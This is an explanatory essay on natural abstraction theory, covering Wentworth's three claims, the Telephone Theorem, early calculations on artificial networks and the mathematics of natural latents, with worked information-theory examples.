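# Natural abstraction theory: can the patterns of the physical world be found from low-level data?

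## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Natural abstraction theory asks whether the physical world determines the patterns people use to describe it, such as trees, dogs and chairs, so that any capable learner could recover them from raw measurements. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), has developed most of the theory, in recent years with David Lorell. They use "abstraction" to mean a summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to some purpose and drops the rest. Here, the purpose is to predict distant parts of the world.

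An uncompressed colour photograph of a dog lying under a tree, 4,000 by 3,000 pixels (dots) in size, is stored as 36 million whole numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Nothing in the file marks where the dog ends and the grass begins, and a pixel of brown fur can hold the same three numbers as a pixel of bark. Yet anyone who looks at the picture sees a dog and a tree at once, and two strangers would largely agree on which pixels belong to which. Either the numbers, and the world that produced them, already determine that division, or the viewers supply it. One photograph can't show which is true, but millions might, because the fur pixels move together when the dog gets up and the bark pixels stay where they are.

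### Three claims under one name

The natural abstraction hypothesis is Wentworth's answer, and his *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits it into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer numbers than the system itself can hold all the information that matters far away.
2. Human-compatibility: those summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
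3. Convergence: minds of many different designs learn and use approximately the same summaries.

There is a good deal of support for the first claim. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth notes that his water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), yet six numbers give its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. His other example is a sled on a slope. Billions of things could conceivably affect its speed, even the phase of the moon, but experimenters get consistent speeds by controlling perhaps a dozen. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the theory, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) regard some version of this claim as uncontentious. It may not hold in every field, though. One commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the social sciences are a notable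 exception.

As Wentworth words them, the second and third claims refer back to "these summaries", so both require that some summaries exist. Apart from that, each claim can be true or false independently of the others. If compact summaries were rare, so that gears and water bottles had them but most things did not, the first claim would be false. The second and third could still be true, because people and every other mind might have words for exactly the things that have summaries. If summaries were everywhere but people mostly ignored them, the second claim would be false and the other two could still be true. This would happen if human language were made up of words like "weed", which groups plants by whether a gardener wants them.

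Convergence can also fail on its own. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a rotating gear. One mind might track the gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Because the weights can vary smoothly, there are infinitely many compact summaries, each keeping slightly different information. Human concepts could correspond to one of these summaries and other minds' concepts to another. For convergence to mean much, the summaries that minds actually use must be roughly discrete, with gaps between them.

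In the opposite case, which matters most for interpreting experiments, minds agree for some reason other than the world. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares learners to sharks and dolphins, which evolved the same body shape from very different ancestors under similar pressures. Similar networks trained on similar data may arrive at similar concepts in the same way, so their agreement does not prove that the concept is a feature of the world. The agreement may also be shallow. An ordinary image classifier labels an apple as a person would, but if someone adds carefully chosen noise that a person barely notices, it confidently labels the image a toaster. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a few studies in which more powerful models had more similar internal representations than weaker ones, though EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) questions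 what such similarity scores mean.

One of Wentworth's arguments for the hypothesis is based on how children learn words. Babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image file holds about eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible files, and the number of ways to sort them into "apple" and "not apple" is 2 raised to that number. (Wentworth rounds the eight million down to a million, which doesn't affect the argument.) A learner that treated every sorting as equally likely would need a label for practically every possible image. Babies must therefore start with a short list of candidate concepts.

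That much seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, but it leaves open where the short list comes from.

Similarities between human minds may come from the world, or babies may inherit them with a human brain. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore treat these similarities as only weak evidence about minds in general.

### Probability, information and networks on a two-pixel camera

The theory's definitions and theorems rest on a few ideas from probability and machine learning, most of which can be illustrated with a two-pixel camera. The camera points at the lawn where the dog lies, and each pixel is either bright or dark. Half of all days are sunny and half are overcast. Each pixel is bright with probability 0.9 on a sunny day and 0.1 on an overcast day. Once the weather is known, learning the value of one pixel doesn't change the probabilities for the other.

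A *random variable* is a quantity with a set of possible values and a probability for each. The first pixel is a random variable that is bright on half of all days. The weather is another, but the camera never records it. It is a *latent variable*, one that helps explain the data without appearing in them. A *generative model* is a description of how the data could have been produced, which can also be run to make new data. Here, that means drawing the weather, then drawing each pixel given the weather.

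*Entropy* measures uncertainty, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The first pixel is equally likely to be bright or dark, so its entropy is 1 bit. If we already know that the day is sunny, the pixel is probably bright, and its entropy drops to 0.47 bits. A pixel that is always bright has an entropy of zero.

*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

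Here both pixels are bright with probability 0.41 and both dark with probability 0.41, and each of the two mixed pictures has probability 0.09. The pair has a joint entropy of 1.68 bits, so the pixels share 2 − 1.68 = 0.32 bits of information. Once the weather is known, the shared information falls to zero. If you know the day is sunny, seeing the first pixel tells you nothing more about the second. Natural latents, the theory's formal test for a pattern, build on this drop.

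Correlation is a weaker measure than mutual information. *The Plan* (2023), one of Wentworth's yearly statements of his research strategy, gives an example. Engineers design a secure device so that the radio signal it leaks has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still recovers the secrets from more complicated statistics of the leak. If the leak and the internal signals had zero mutual information, no analysis of the leak could have recovered the secrets.

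*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the cost of using a wrong model Q for data that really follow P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

If someone models the two pixels as unrelated fair coins, giving each of the four possible pictures a probability of 0.25, the KL divergence is 0.32 bits per picture. This equals the mutual information because the model's only mistake is to ignore the information the pixels share. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives 0.38 bits. Real patterns fit exact definitions only approximately, and KL divergence can measure the mismatch.

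A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit the data. If the camera had a third pixel, a network could be trained to predict it from the first two. The best prediction gives the third pixel a probability of being bright of 0.89 when the first two are bright, 0.5 when they disagree and 0.11 when both are dark. These probabilities depend only on how likely the day is to be sunny (about 99%, 50% and 1%). A network that predicts well therefore contains an estimate of the weather, or something equivalent, even though its training data had no weather labels.

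*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a trained network represents and computes. In this case it would mean finding the internal number that rises and falls with the sunshine, which is easy with three pixels and one latent variable. In a large network, nobody has a list of the latent variables beforehand or knows which parts of the network to treat as units. Wentworth complains that researchers pick a unit that is easy to measure, such as a single neuron, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things.

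Language models process and predict *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. "Dog" may be a single token, while a rarer word splits into several. The word "dog" already reflects people's decisions about what counts as a dog, whereas a pixel value involves no such decision. This is one reason to prefer images for testing the theory.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

Most of this work appears on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Natural Abstraction* page lists posts going back to December 2019. In an April 2021 post, Wentworth described a project, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, to test the hypothesis. Its ultimate aim was a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that anyone could apply to an environment to get its abstractions in a standard format. The field has stayed small, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's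 *Natural abstractions* entry. Much of the mathematics first appeared in informal posts, and Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review partly to turn some of it into proper proofs.

The question matters because people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states that make them up. Wentworth's preferred plan for alignment is to find a good goal among an AI's internal concepts and redirect the system's own planning towards it. That requires knowing what an internal concept refers to. A concept that engineers take for "dog" might match dogs in every test photograph but something else in unfamiliar conditions, in which case they would have aimed the system at the wrong thing. If the hypothesis holds, human concepts will usually have a counterpart inside the machine. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that this would help even if human values as a whole turned out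 not to be a natural abstraction, because interpretability researchers could still find recognisable concepts. If the hypothesis is false, they suggest, researchers may need to put more work into making AI systems use human concepts.

### Starting from the world or from the network

Wentworth and Lorell pursue the question in two ways, which their 2025 update, *The Plan*, calls the territory-first and mind-first prongs. Territory-first work studies physical systems to find the properties that make one summary uniquely suited to them. Their standard example is a gas in a box. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume help any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligence, predict the gas's motion. The explanation relies on facts about molecules and almost none about minds.

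Dogs are a harder case for the theory than gases because everyone knows in advance what the answer should be. A commenter on *Natural Latents* (2024) observed that thermodynamics began with the fact that heat moves things and only later arrived at its concepts, which felt more natural to the commenter than starting from "dogs are things" and working backwards. The worry is fair, because a theorist who wants the answer "dog" can keep adjusting a definition until it gives that answer. Wentworth guards against this by checking the same mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, which leaves less room to tailor it to any one of them.

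In mind-first work, researchers train a network on data from the physical world, ideally images or video, and use interpretability to see what it represents and how. They repeat this with other designs and datasets and look for what recurs. Wentworth and Lorell hope to find general laws for how structure in the surroundings ends up inside a network, without having to know beforehand what that structure is. Researchers could then use trained networks to discover natural abstractions. One difficulty is that whatever recurs may come from the training that the networks share.

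Progress on either route should help the other, but the territory-first route is further along. It received most of the effort in the years before the update and produced the theorems. For the mind-first route, Wentworth and Lorell list some possible mathematical tools but concede that none yet answers the core question of how a network comes to represent its environment.

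## Why most low-level detail stops mattering at a distance

A sealed box of gas has one best summary because collisions between its molecules magnify small errors. Suppose the molecules are hard, frictionless billiard balls in a row, with gaps ten times as long as a ball is wide. A player shoots the first ball along the row with an aim that is off by a billionth of a degree. The ball hits its neighbour very slightly off-centre, and the neighbour leaves with an error about ten times as large, since each collision multiplies the error by roughly the gap divided by the ball's diameter. After nine collisions the error is one degree, and the ball set moving by the tenth collision misses the next one. In air, a molecule travels a couple of hundred times its own width between collisions and has billions of collisions a second, so even a very precise measurement of where the molecules started soon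 becomes useless.

The total energy, by contrast, stays the same, because collisions only pass energy from ball to ball. Someone who knows it to within 1% now will still know it to within 1% after a trillion collisions. The number of balls and the volume of the box don't change either. Together these three numbers determine the temperature and pressure, and nothing else about the gas's current state helps predict what it will be doing much later.

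This happens even though the balls obey deterministic laws that also run backwards, so in principle no information disappears. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, an essay that restates the gas example, explains the loss in terms of digits. A ball's exact position is a number with endless decimals, and as the balls collide, later and later decimals affect where they go. An observer who measured ten digits knows nothing about the eleventh, which soon determines whether a ball goes left or right. The early measurements still carry information, but only about the known and unknown digits in combination. Similarly, if someone tosses two coins out of sight and reports that they match, the listener learns one bit about the pair but nothing about either coin.

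The essay also argues that such sensitivity is normal. Suppose a function has a million input bits and one output bit, which is set by a coin toss for each possible input. Someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits can expect to have less than a millionth of a billionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions with that many inputs are like this. Physical laws aren't random functions, so the calculation proves nothing about gases, but it suggests that quantities like energy, which a few unknown digits barely affect, are the exception.

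Greater intelligence doesn't improve long-range predictions much. In *A rough and incomplete review* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how well anyone could predict the velocity of particle number 57 after a long time. A student learning physics can improve the forecast until it matches the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard spread of molecular speeds for a given average energy. After that, the forecast gets no better until the observer knows the starting conditions precisely enough, and has enough computing power, to simulate every collision. A superintelligence with excellent instruments that still weren't precise enough for this would make the same forecast as a human physicist. Wentworth makes the general point, in a comment on his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that which information reaches distant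 places is mostly a property of the universe, as energy conservation is, and that aliens with a very different physics would still have to respect it.

### Where the gas example stops working

The argument works only if the motion in the box is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. The motion of a single ball on an empty rectangular table follows a simple formula, as Wolfram Science's *Billiards* notes, and is not chaotic, though it can become sensitive to the starting conditions if the table has round obstacles. Without obstacles or other balls, a small error in aim grows only in proportion to time, and the ball's direction remains predictable for a long while.

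It also needs a gas that has had time to settle. Just after someone opens a valve between a full chamber and an empty one, the gas is still rushing through, and predicting what it will do requires knowing where it is as well as how much energy it has. The atmosphere never settles because the sun keeps heating it unevenly, so three numbers are far too few for a weather forecast. Soares points out that the distributions of statistical mechanics are useful in practice even though the universe is not in equilibrium. He calls it a "wild hope" that concepts like trees and windows might work similarly to energy.

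Finally, the observer must start with some uncertainty. An omniscient observer could follow particle 57 forever, although Soares doubts that exact starting conditions exist, given quantum physics.

Some physical systems preserve fine detail very well. A one-terabyte hard disk holds about eight trillion bits, and its owner can read back practically all of them years later. Cells copy the three billion letters of a human genome so accurately that parents pass on nearly all of them unchanged, and a change to a single letter causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit it from both parents. A summary of these systems that left out the fine detail would miss what matters. The disk's contents are still far smaller than a full description of its atoms, so they are a summary, but one with trillions of parts. Any general theorem about what survives over time therefore has to allow for systems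 in which a very large number of quantities survive.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth generalised the gas argument in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), which takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem covers any chain of variables

M0 → M1 → M2 → …

in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. M0 is the original message, and Mn is what the nth player whispers. Write fn(Mn) for the probabilities that a listener who hears Mn should assign to the possible values of M0. Then:

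1. The mutual information I(M0; Mn) never rises as n grows.
2. fn(Mn) contains all the information that Mn has about M0.
3. Far enough along the chain, fn(Mn) almost stops changing from one step to the next.

In other words, whatever information about M0 survives in the limit is carried by a quantity that each step approximately conserves.

The proof starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result that passing a message on can't add information about its source. Mutual information can't fall below zero either. If it starts out finite, it must therefore level off, and the drops between late steps must shrink towards nothing. The size of each drop is

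I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mn+1) = average of D( P(M0 | Mn) ‖ P(M0 | Mn+1) )

where D is the KL divergence. When the drop is tiny, two listeners who hear neighbouring messages end up with nearly the same beliefs about M0. This also holds for two late listeners who stand far apart, because all the remaining drops together are small. Chan, Lang and Jenner turned this reasoning into a full proof that fn(Mn) converges.

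Physical systems contain many such chains because influences travel locally. In Wentworth's example, someone tries to work out a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Each layer of air passes a message to the next. The air is predictably cooler than the toaster, so an observer can correct for the difference. Unpredictable currents are noise, which destroys information. In the box of gas, the successive messages are snapshots of all the molecules at later and later times, and the conserved quantities are energy, particle number and volume. Applying the theorem requires choosing the layers, and different choices can give different summaries.

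Two bits are enough to show the effect. Suppose M0 consists of two fair coin tosses. At every step, the noisy bit has a 10% chance of flipping, while the clean bit is copied perfectly. After n steps the noisy bit differs from the original with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, which gives these values for the information that remains, in bits:

| Steps | Noisy bit | Clean bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
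| 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The value after two steps is the same 0.32 bits that the two pixels on the lawn shared, because going from one pixel to the weather and on to the other pixel also takes two steps, each with a 10% error. After ten steps, the noisy bit matches the original only 55% of the time. A distant listener can therefore be certain of the clean bit in M0, whose value is the conserved quantity, but can guess the noisy bit only slightly better than chance.

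Some information can survive indefinitely even when the quantity carrying it is never copied exactly. Wentworth's own post contains an example, which is an exception to the claim in his update that information either survives perfectly or disappears. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, each with an independent error of about a millimetre, and throws the original away. They then cut two more to match each of those, and so on. Errors build up along every line of descent. The average length is never exactly the same in two successive generations, but it changes less and less. Between the ninth generation and the tenth, which has 1,024 strings, the typical change is 1/32 of a millimetre. In the limit, a whole generation gives as much information about the original as one string cut directly from it.

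In an appendix to their review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner warn that readers who know the theorem only from summaries will probably miss this. Wentworth suspects that every quantity conserved only in the limit involves this kind of averaging, but he has not proved it.

How much the theorem achieves is disputed. Lang argued in a comment under the original post that the mathematics is close to a tautology, though he called his comment an "uncharitable summary". He considered it obvious that the probabilities of M0 given Mn contain everything Mn reveals about M0, and that a finite stock of information can't keep shrinking by large amounts. He thought it would be useful to replace those probabilities with something simple, such as a pressure or an average, but he had no idea how to find such quantities in general. He also pointed out that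 the theorem keeps M0 fixed and varies the distant message. An abstraction of a dog should help with predictions about many distant things, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one summary will work for all of them.

Both complaints seem right about the mathematics, and the appendix adds a third, that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. The theorem also holds for a chain that preserves every detail, like a hard disk copied perfectly again and again. Researchers therefore have to check in each system whether the surviving summary is small.

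### Early calculations on artificial networks

Wentworth began checking the idea before he had the theorem. Calculating exactly which information reaches distant parts of a network is infeasible in general because the problem is #P-hard, a class believed to be even harder than NP-hard problems. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), he therefore used a case that ordinary matrix algebra can handle.

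Wentworth built an artificial network of 50,000 variables by scattering points on a plane and joining neighbours into triangles. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables feeding into it, plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The layout imitates physical space, where most things are far apart and interact only through what lies between them. He suggests picturing a solid object whose small parts pull on one another while heat shakes them.

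He then picked two distant patches of 109 and 129 variables and computed the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in the other. A singular value decomposition breaks the resulting table into separate links, each pairing a weighted sum of one patch's variables with a weighted sum of the other's. A link's singular value measures how strongly its two sums vary together. In a linear-Gaussian network, the number of non-zero singular values is the number of summary variables needed to capture all the information one patch contains about the other.

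The values fell very fast, with the five largest at about 599,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Computers round their numbers, so a true zero shows up as a small positive value, and someone has to decide which values are truly nonzero. Wentworth judged that at most seven were, and probably only three, so about three numbers could stand in for more than a hundred.

Wentworth used a third patch to test whether the summary depended on which distant patch it was used for, a question close to the gap that Lang later found in the theorem. Between the first and third patches, the values were about 750 billion, 59 billion, 250 million and 2,200, which again suggested three real links. He then compared the weighted sums of the first patch's variables that mattered to each distant patch. The top two sums matched, with correlations of about 0.996. At least in this network, nearly the same summary worked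 for both distant patches.

Wentworth tested whether the summaries were small only because the patches had small boundaries. Any influence between a patch and the rest of the network has to cross the patch's boundary, so the boundary variables alone would always make an adequate summary. As Wentworth enlarged a patch step by step, the number of boundary variables grew, but the number of summary variables stayed flat.

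The results depended on the design of the network, though less than Wentworth expected. He also tried Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which links join points at random regardless of position and few points are far apart. Summaries there needed ten or twelve variables, and different distant patches gave the same ones only some of the time. If the links are weak, noise wipes out everything, and if they are strong, the whole network moves together. Either way the summary is tiny for an uninteresting reason, so Wentworth set the strength at the border between the two. He argued, plausibly but without proof, that a system that abstracts well at that strength should abstract well at any strength.

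Wentworth concluded that this artificial world "abstracts well". The calculations support this for one family of random networks, and they show that small, shared summaries can appear without anyone building them in. They aren't evidence about human concepts, because a random network contains nothing that people have a word for. It also contains nothing like an animal or a thermostat. One commenter noted that things that regulate a quantity depend on many carefully adjusted parts, which random weights would rarely produce.

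The September update reported a more serious limit. Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear, but this failed. A chaotic system keeps returning close to earlier states by long routes that lie outside any small region, so local calculations can't reveal what information chaos will eventually wipe out. The linear networks had lost information only through added noise, so experiments on them didn't test the method on chaos, which is what wipes out information in the gas.

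He went back to theory because of this failure. He had already worked out that only exact constraints conserve information perfectly, but had set the result aside as a dead end because he wanted one that applied to noisy systems. Two and a half months later, he realised that information must level off along any chain of nested layers, which made the old result relevant again. It appealed to him in practice because finding conserved quantities means solving equations, which is usually far easier than summing over every possible state of a large system. But when he and a colleague later tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which cells switch on and off by fixed rules, it "basically did not work", by his own account.

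### Finite distances and hidden codes

The theorem concerns a limit, but everyday concepts matter at ordinary distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner again use the example of the rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away. In another galaxy, or at the end of the universe, noise has erased all information about the gear, including its speed. Taken literally, the limit would therefore discard the gear's speed, which is the concept the theory is meant to explain.

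The copied bits show the same problem. If the chance of a flip at each step is 0.1% instead of 10%, 0.92 bits of the original 1 bit of information remain after ten steps, so the bit looks conserved. After a thousand steps, about 0.013 bits remain. Whether the bit belongs in the summary depends on how far away the observer is, and the theorem gives no cut-off. It also doesn't show whether there are distinct levels of abstraction with gaps between them or whether detail fades smoothly with distance.

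Soares objected that the theorem was not even the limit of sensible results about finite cases. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. According to *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he nevertheless used the theorem as the main foundation of his mathematics of abstraction for about a year and a half. His later work looks for information repeated across many parts of a system, which *Abstractions as Redundant Information* presents as a cleaner way to find the same summaries. The theorems about natural latents in *Natural Latents* (2025) allow for approximation.

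The theorem also does not determine what form the surviving information takes. A physicist can describe the same gas by its energy, particle number and volume or by its pressure, temperature and volume, and converting between these two descriptions is easy, but some other conversions are practically impossible. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a way of scrambling data that is easy to carry out but not feasible to undo. The scrambled version shares all its information with the original, so a chain that passed it along perfectly would count as conserving the original message, even though no listener could read it. Similarly, if one mind stored a gear's speed as a plain number and another stored it scrambled in this way, both would hold the same information by the theorem's measure.

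## Natural latents: a formal test for a pattern

Two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal parts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same scene and make identical predictions about it, but explain those predictions with different concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2025) asks what Alice's concept must be like for her to know, before she has seen Bob's model, that his concepts determine hers.

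In the paper's set-up, X1 and X2 are two observations, such as two patches of a photograph or the state of a machine at two times. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of X1 and X2. Each also has a latent variable, Λ (lambda), that accounts for any connection between X1 and X2, as the weather does for the two pixels on the lawn. Their latent variables can otherwise be anything.

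### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X1 and X2 if they are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ)

Real patterns rarely satisfy this exactly, so the definition allows an error of up to ε bits:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the average information that X1 and X2 still share once we know Λ. For two observations, it equals the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which X1 and X2 are independent given Λ.

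A variable R is *redundant* across X1 and X2 if either one alone is enough to work it out. In other words, there are functions f1 and f2 such that

R = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

The approximate version says that someone who sees only one of the observations has at most ε bits of uncertainty left about R:

H(R | X1) ≤ ε and H(R | X2) ≤ ε

Each condition is easy to meet on its own. A complete record of the scene mediates between any two parts of it, and a constant is redundant across all the parts. Together, the conditions require a summary to hold enough information to mediate, but not so much that it stops being redundant. A *natural latent* is a variable that satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately.

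The weather on the lawn passes only one of these tests. It mediates exactly between the two pixels, but it is far from redundant, because one pixel leaves 0.47 of the weather's 1 bit unknown. If the camera instead had two patches of nine pixels, each pixel still right 90% of the time, a majority vote within one patch would give the wrong weather on only about one day in 1,100. At most 0.01 bits would then be unknown, and the weather would be a very good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest splitting 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias into two batches of 500 and looking for the natural latent between the batches, because a single roll gives little information about the bias.

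### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The paper's central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and R is redundant across them, then Λ determines R. By analogy, if two people in separate rooms, with no way to communicate, always give the same answer to a question, their answer can't depend on anything that happens separately in either room. Something they both already had must have fixed it.

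The proof of the exact case follows the same reasoning. For any fixed value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But both equal R, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of R.

With errors, the paper proves the theorem using diagrams of which variables depend on which, but ordinary rules for entropy give the same result:

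H(R | Λ) = I(R; X1 | Λ) + H(R | X1, Λ)
≤ I(R, X2; X1 | Λ) + H(R | X1)
= I(X2; X1 | Λ) + I(R; X1 | X2, Λ) + H(R | X1)
≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R | X2) + H(R | X1)

The top line splits the uncertainty about R into a part that X1 would remove and a part that would remain. The next two lines follow because X1 gives at least as much information about R and X2 together as about R alone, and then separate out the information X1 gives about X2. The last line holds because X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than there is. So if the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, Λ leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of R unknown.

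Several useful facts about a natural latent N follow immediately:

- Every other mediator determines N, because N is redundant. N is therefore the smallest mediator.
- N determines every other redundant variable, because N mediates. N is therefore the largest redundant variable.
- Any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other. They hold the same information under different labels, like a length in inches and the same length in centimetres.

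This partly answers the worry about the rotating gear, in which one mind tracks speed and temperature and another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. If two parts of the gear each reveal both quantities, the weighted sum fails the mediation test, because the parts still share information once the sum is known. Only the pair, or a relabelling of it, passes. But any relabelling passes, however awkward, so a mind that stored the pair scrambled by a one-way permutation would pass too.

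### What Alice can guarantee

By the paper's translatability theorem, if Alice and Bob agree about X1 and X2, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" direction follows from the minimality result above, because Bob's latent mediates by assumption and every mediator determines any natural latent.

The converse has a short proof. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent variable, because X1 and X2 are independent given X1. If Alice's guarantee holds for every latent Bob could choose, then X1 must determine her latent. Bob could also have chosen X2, so X2 must determine it too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and it mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

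The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same X1 and X2, and Bob's latent explains the whole connection between those two parts. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

Alice needs weaker conditions if she only wants to recover something from Bob's model. A commenter on *Natural Latents* suggested that an AI's latent might satisfy mediation while a human's satisfies redundancy. The human could then, in principle, work out the quantity they cared about from the AI's internal state, even for observations that only the AI had made. The commenter added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine, and the redundancy condition fails for those things.

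### A bicycle's colour and a coin's median

The paper's standard example of a redundant variable is the colour of a bicycle, which we can work out from any small patch of its frame. Suppose there are eight equally likely colours, so that the colour carries 3 bits, and suppose that a program looking at one patch names the right colour 99% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how much one patch can leave unknown:

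H(colour | patch) ≤ h(0.01) + 0.01 × log₂ 7 ≈ 0.081 + 0.028 ≈ 0.11 bits

Here h(0.01) is the entropy of whether the program has made a mistake, which happens 1% of the time. The other term accounts for the uncertainty about which of the seven other colours is right if it has. By the theorem, any exact mediator between two patches leaves at most 0.22 bits of the colour unknown. If Bob's model fully explains why the patches match, it must contain at least 2.78 of the 3 bits, whether or not Bob has a word for colour.

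The colour alone may still not be a natural latent. Suppose the light falling on the bicycle has four equally likely levels, and each patch also shows which level it is. The patches then share 2 bits that the colour doesn't explain, so the colour fails as a mediator. The combination of colour and light level passes, provided that nothing else links the patches. In a real photograph, dirt, reflections or the camera's distortions might also link them.

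The paper works through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one.

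They can disagree only if the coin is almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt for roughly 6% of the possible biases, and for those it is uncertain by about 1 bit. That suggests an error of around 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias then determines Carol's median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. An exercise in the paper halves this bound, because Carol computes the median from the first batch, which determines it exactly.

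The median holds at most 1 bit, while the two batches share nearly 4 bits of information about the bias. Knowing the median therefore leaves the batches strongly dependent, so the median is not a natural latent here. The example illustrates the theorem, which needs one variable that mediates and another that is redundant, but it doesn't show that any single variable does both.

### When a natural latent exists

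Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Redundancy requires that X1 and X2 always satisfy an equation f1(X1) = f2(X2), which the paper calls a deterministic constraint. Mediation requires that X1 and X2 have no other connection. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the two observations are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them.

Two strings of 20 bits meet this condition if their first ten bits always match and the rest are independent coin tosses. The ten shared bits are the natural latent. In a table of every pair of strings, the pairs that can occur form 1,024 separate blocks, one for each setting of the shared bits. Knowing the block tells us everything we could learn about one string from the other.

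Wentworth and Lorell also apply the idea to chains like those in the Telephone Theorem. In the chain with one clean bit and one noisy bit, the clean bit is a natural latent between the original message and the message 20 steps later. Both messages contain it exactly, and they share only 0.0001 bits beyond it. The original message and the message one step later share 0.53 bits beyond the clean bit, which is far too much for it to pass the test. The test gives a definite error at every distance, which a theorem about the limit does not.

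Exact natural latents are fragile. Suppose X1 and X2 are imperfectly correlated Gaussian quantities, such as two noisy measurements of the same length. Any value of X1 can occur with any value of X2, although some combinations are very unlikely. A redundant variable must be computable from either quantity alone, so f1(X1) = f2(X2) for every combination. If we hold X2 fixed and vary X1, f1(X1) cannot change, so the variable must be a constant. A constant explains none of the correlation, so X1 and X2 have no exact natural latent.

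Information theory had two measures of what variables have in common long before natural latents, and *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects them. Gács and Körner's, from 1973, is the entropy of the largest variable that each observer can compute with certainty from their own observation. Wyner's, from 1975, is the smallest amount of information about the observations that an exact mediator can carry. Mutual information always lies between the two:

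Gács–Körner ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ Wyner

An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. The table gives them in bits for four pairs of variables.

| Pair | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical fair bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but a fresh toss replaces one bit 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| The two pixels on the lawn | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Two Gaussians with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.58 |

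A 1% chance of noise reduces the Gács–Körner measure to zero but barely changes the other measures. Since almost every measurement has some noise, a theory of natural latents that didn't allow for errors would almost never apply.

Redundancy as the paper defines it is too strict for a quantity like length, which has endless decimals that no measurement can supply. A gentler version allows us to remain unsure of Λ, as long as the other observation wouldn't help much:

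I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) uses this version to work out the smallest possible errors for Gaussian pairs. If two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, the true length mediates exactly between them, but each measurement lacks 0.42 bits of information about the length that the other would supply. No exact mediator has a smaller redundancy error than this for both measurements. If we accept 0.05 bits of unexplained connection, the redundancy error falls to 0.26 bits. When all the errors are equal, the smallest they can be is 0.16 bits, so no natural latent of any kind has all its errors below that.

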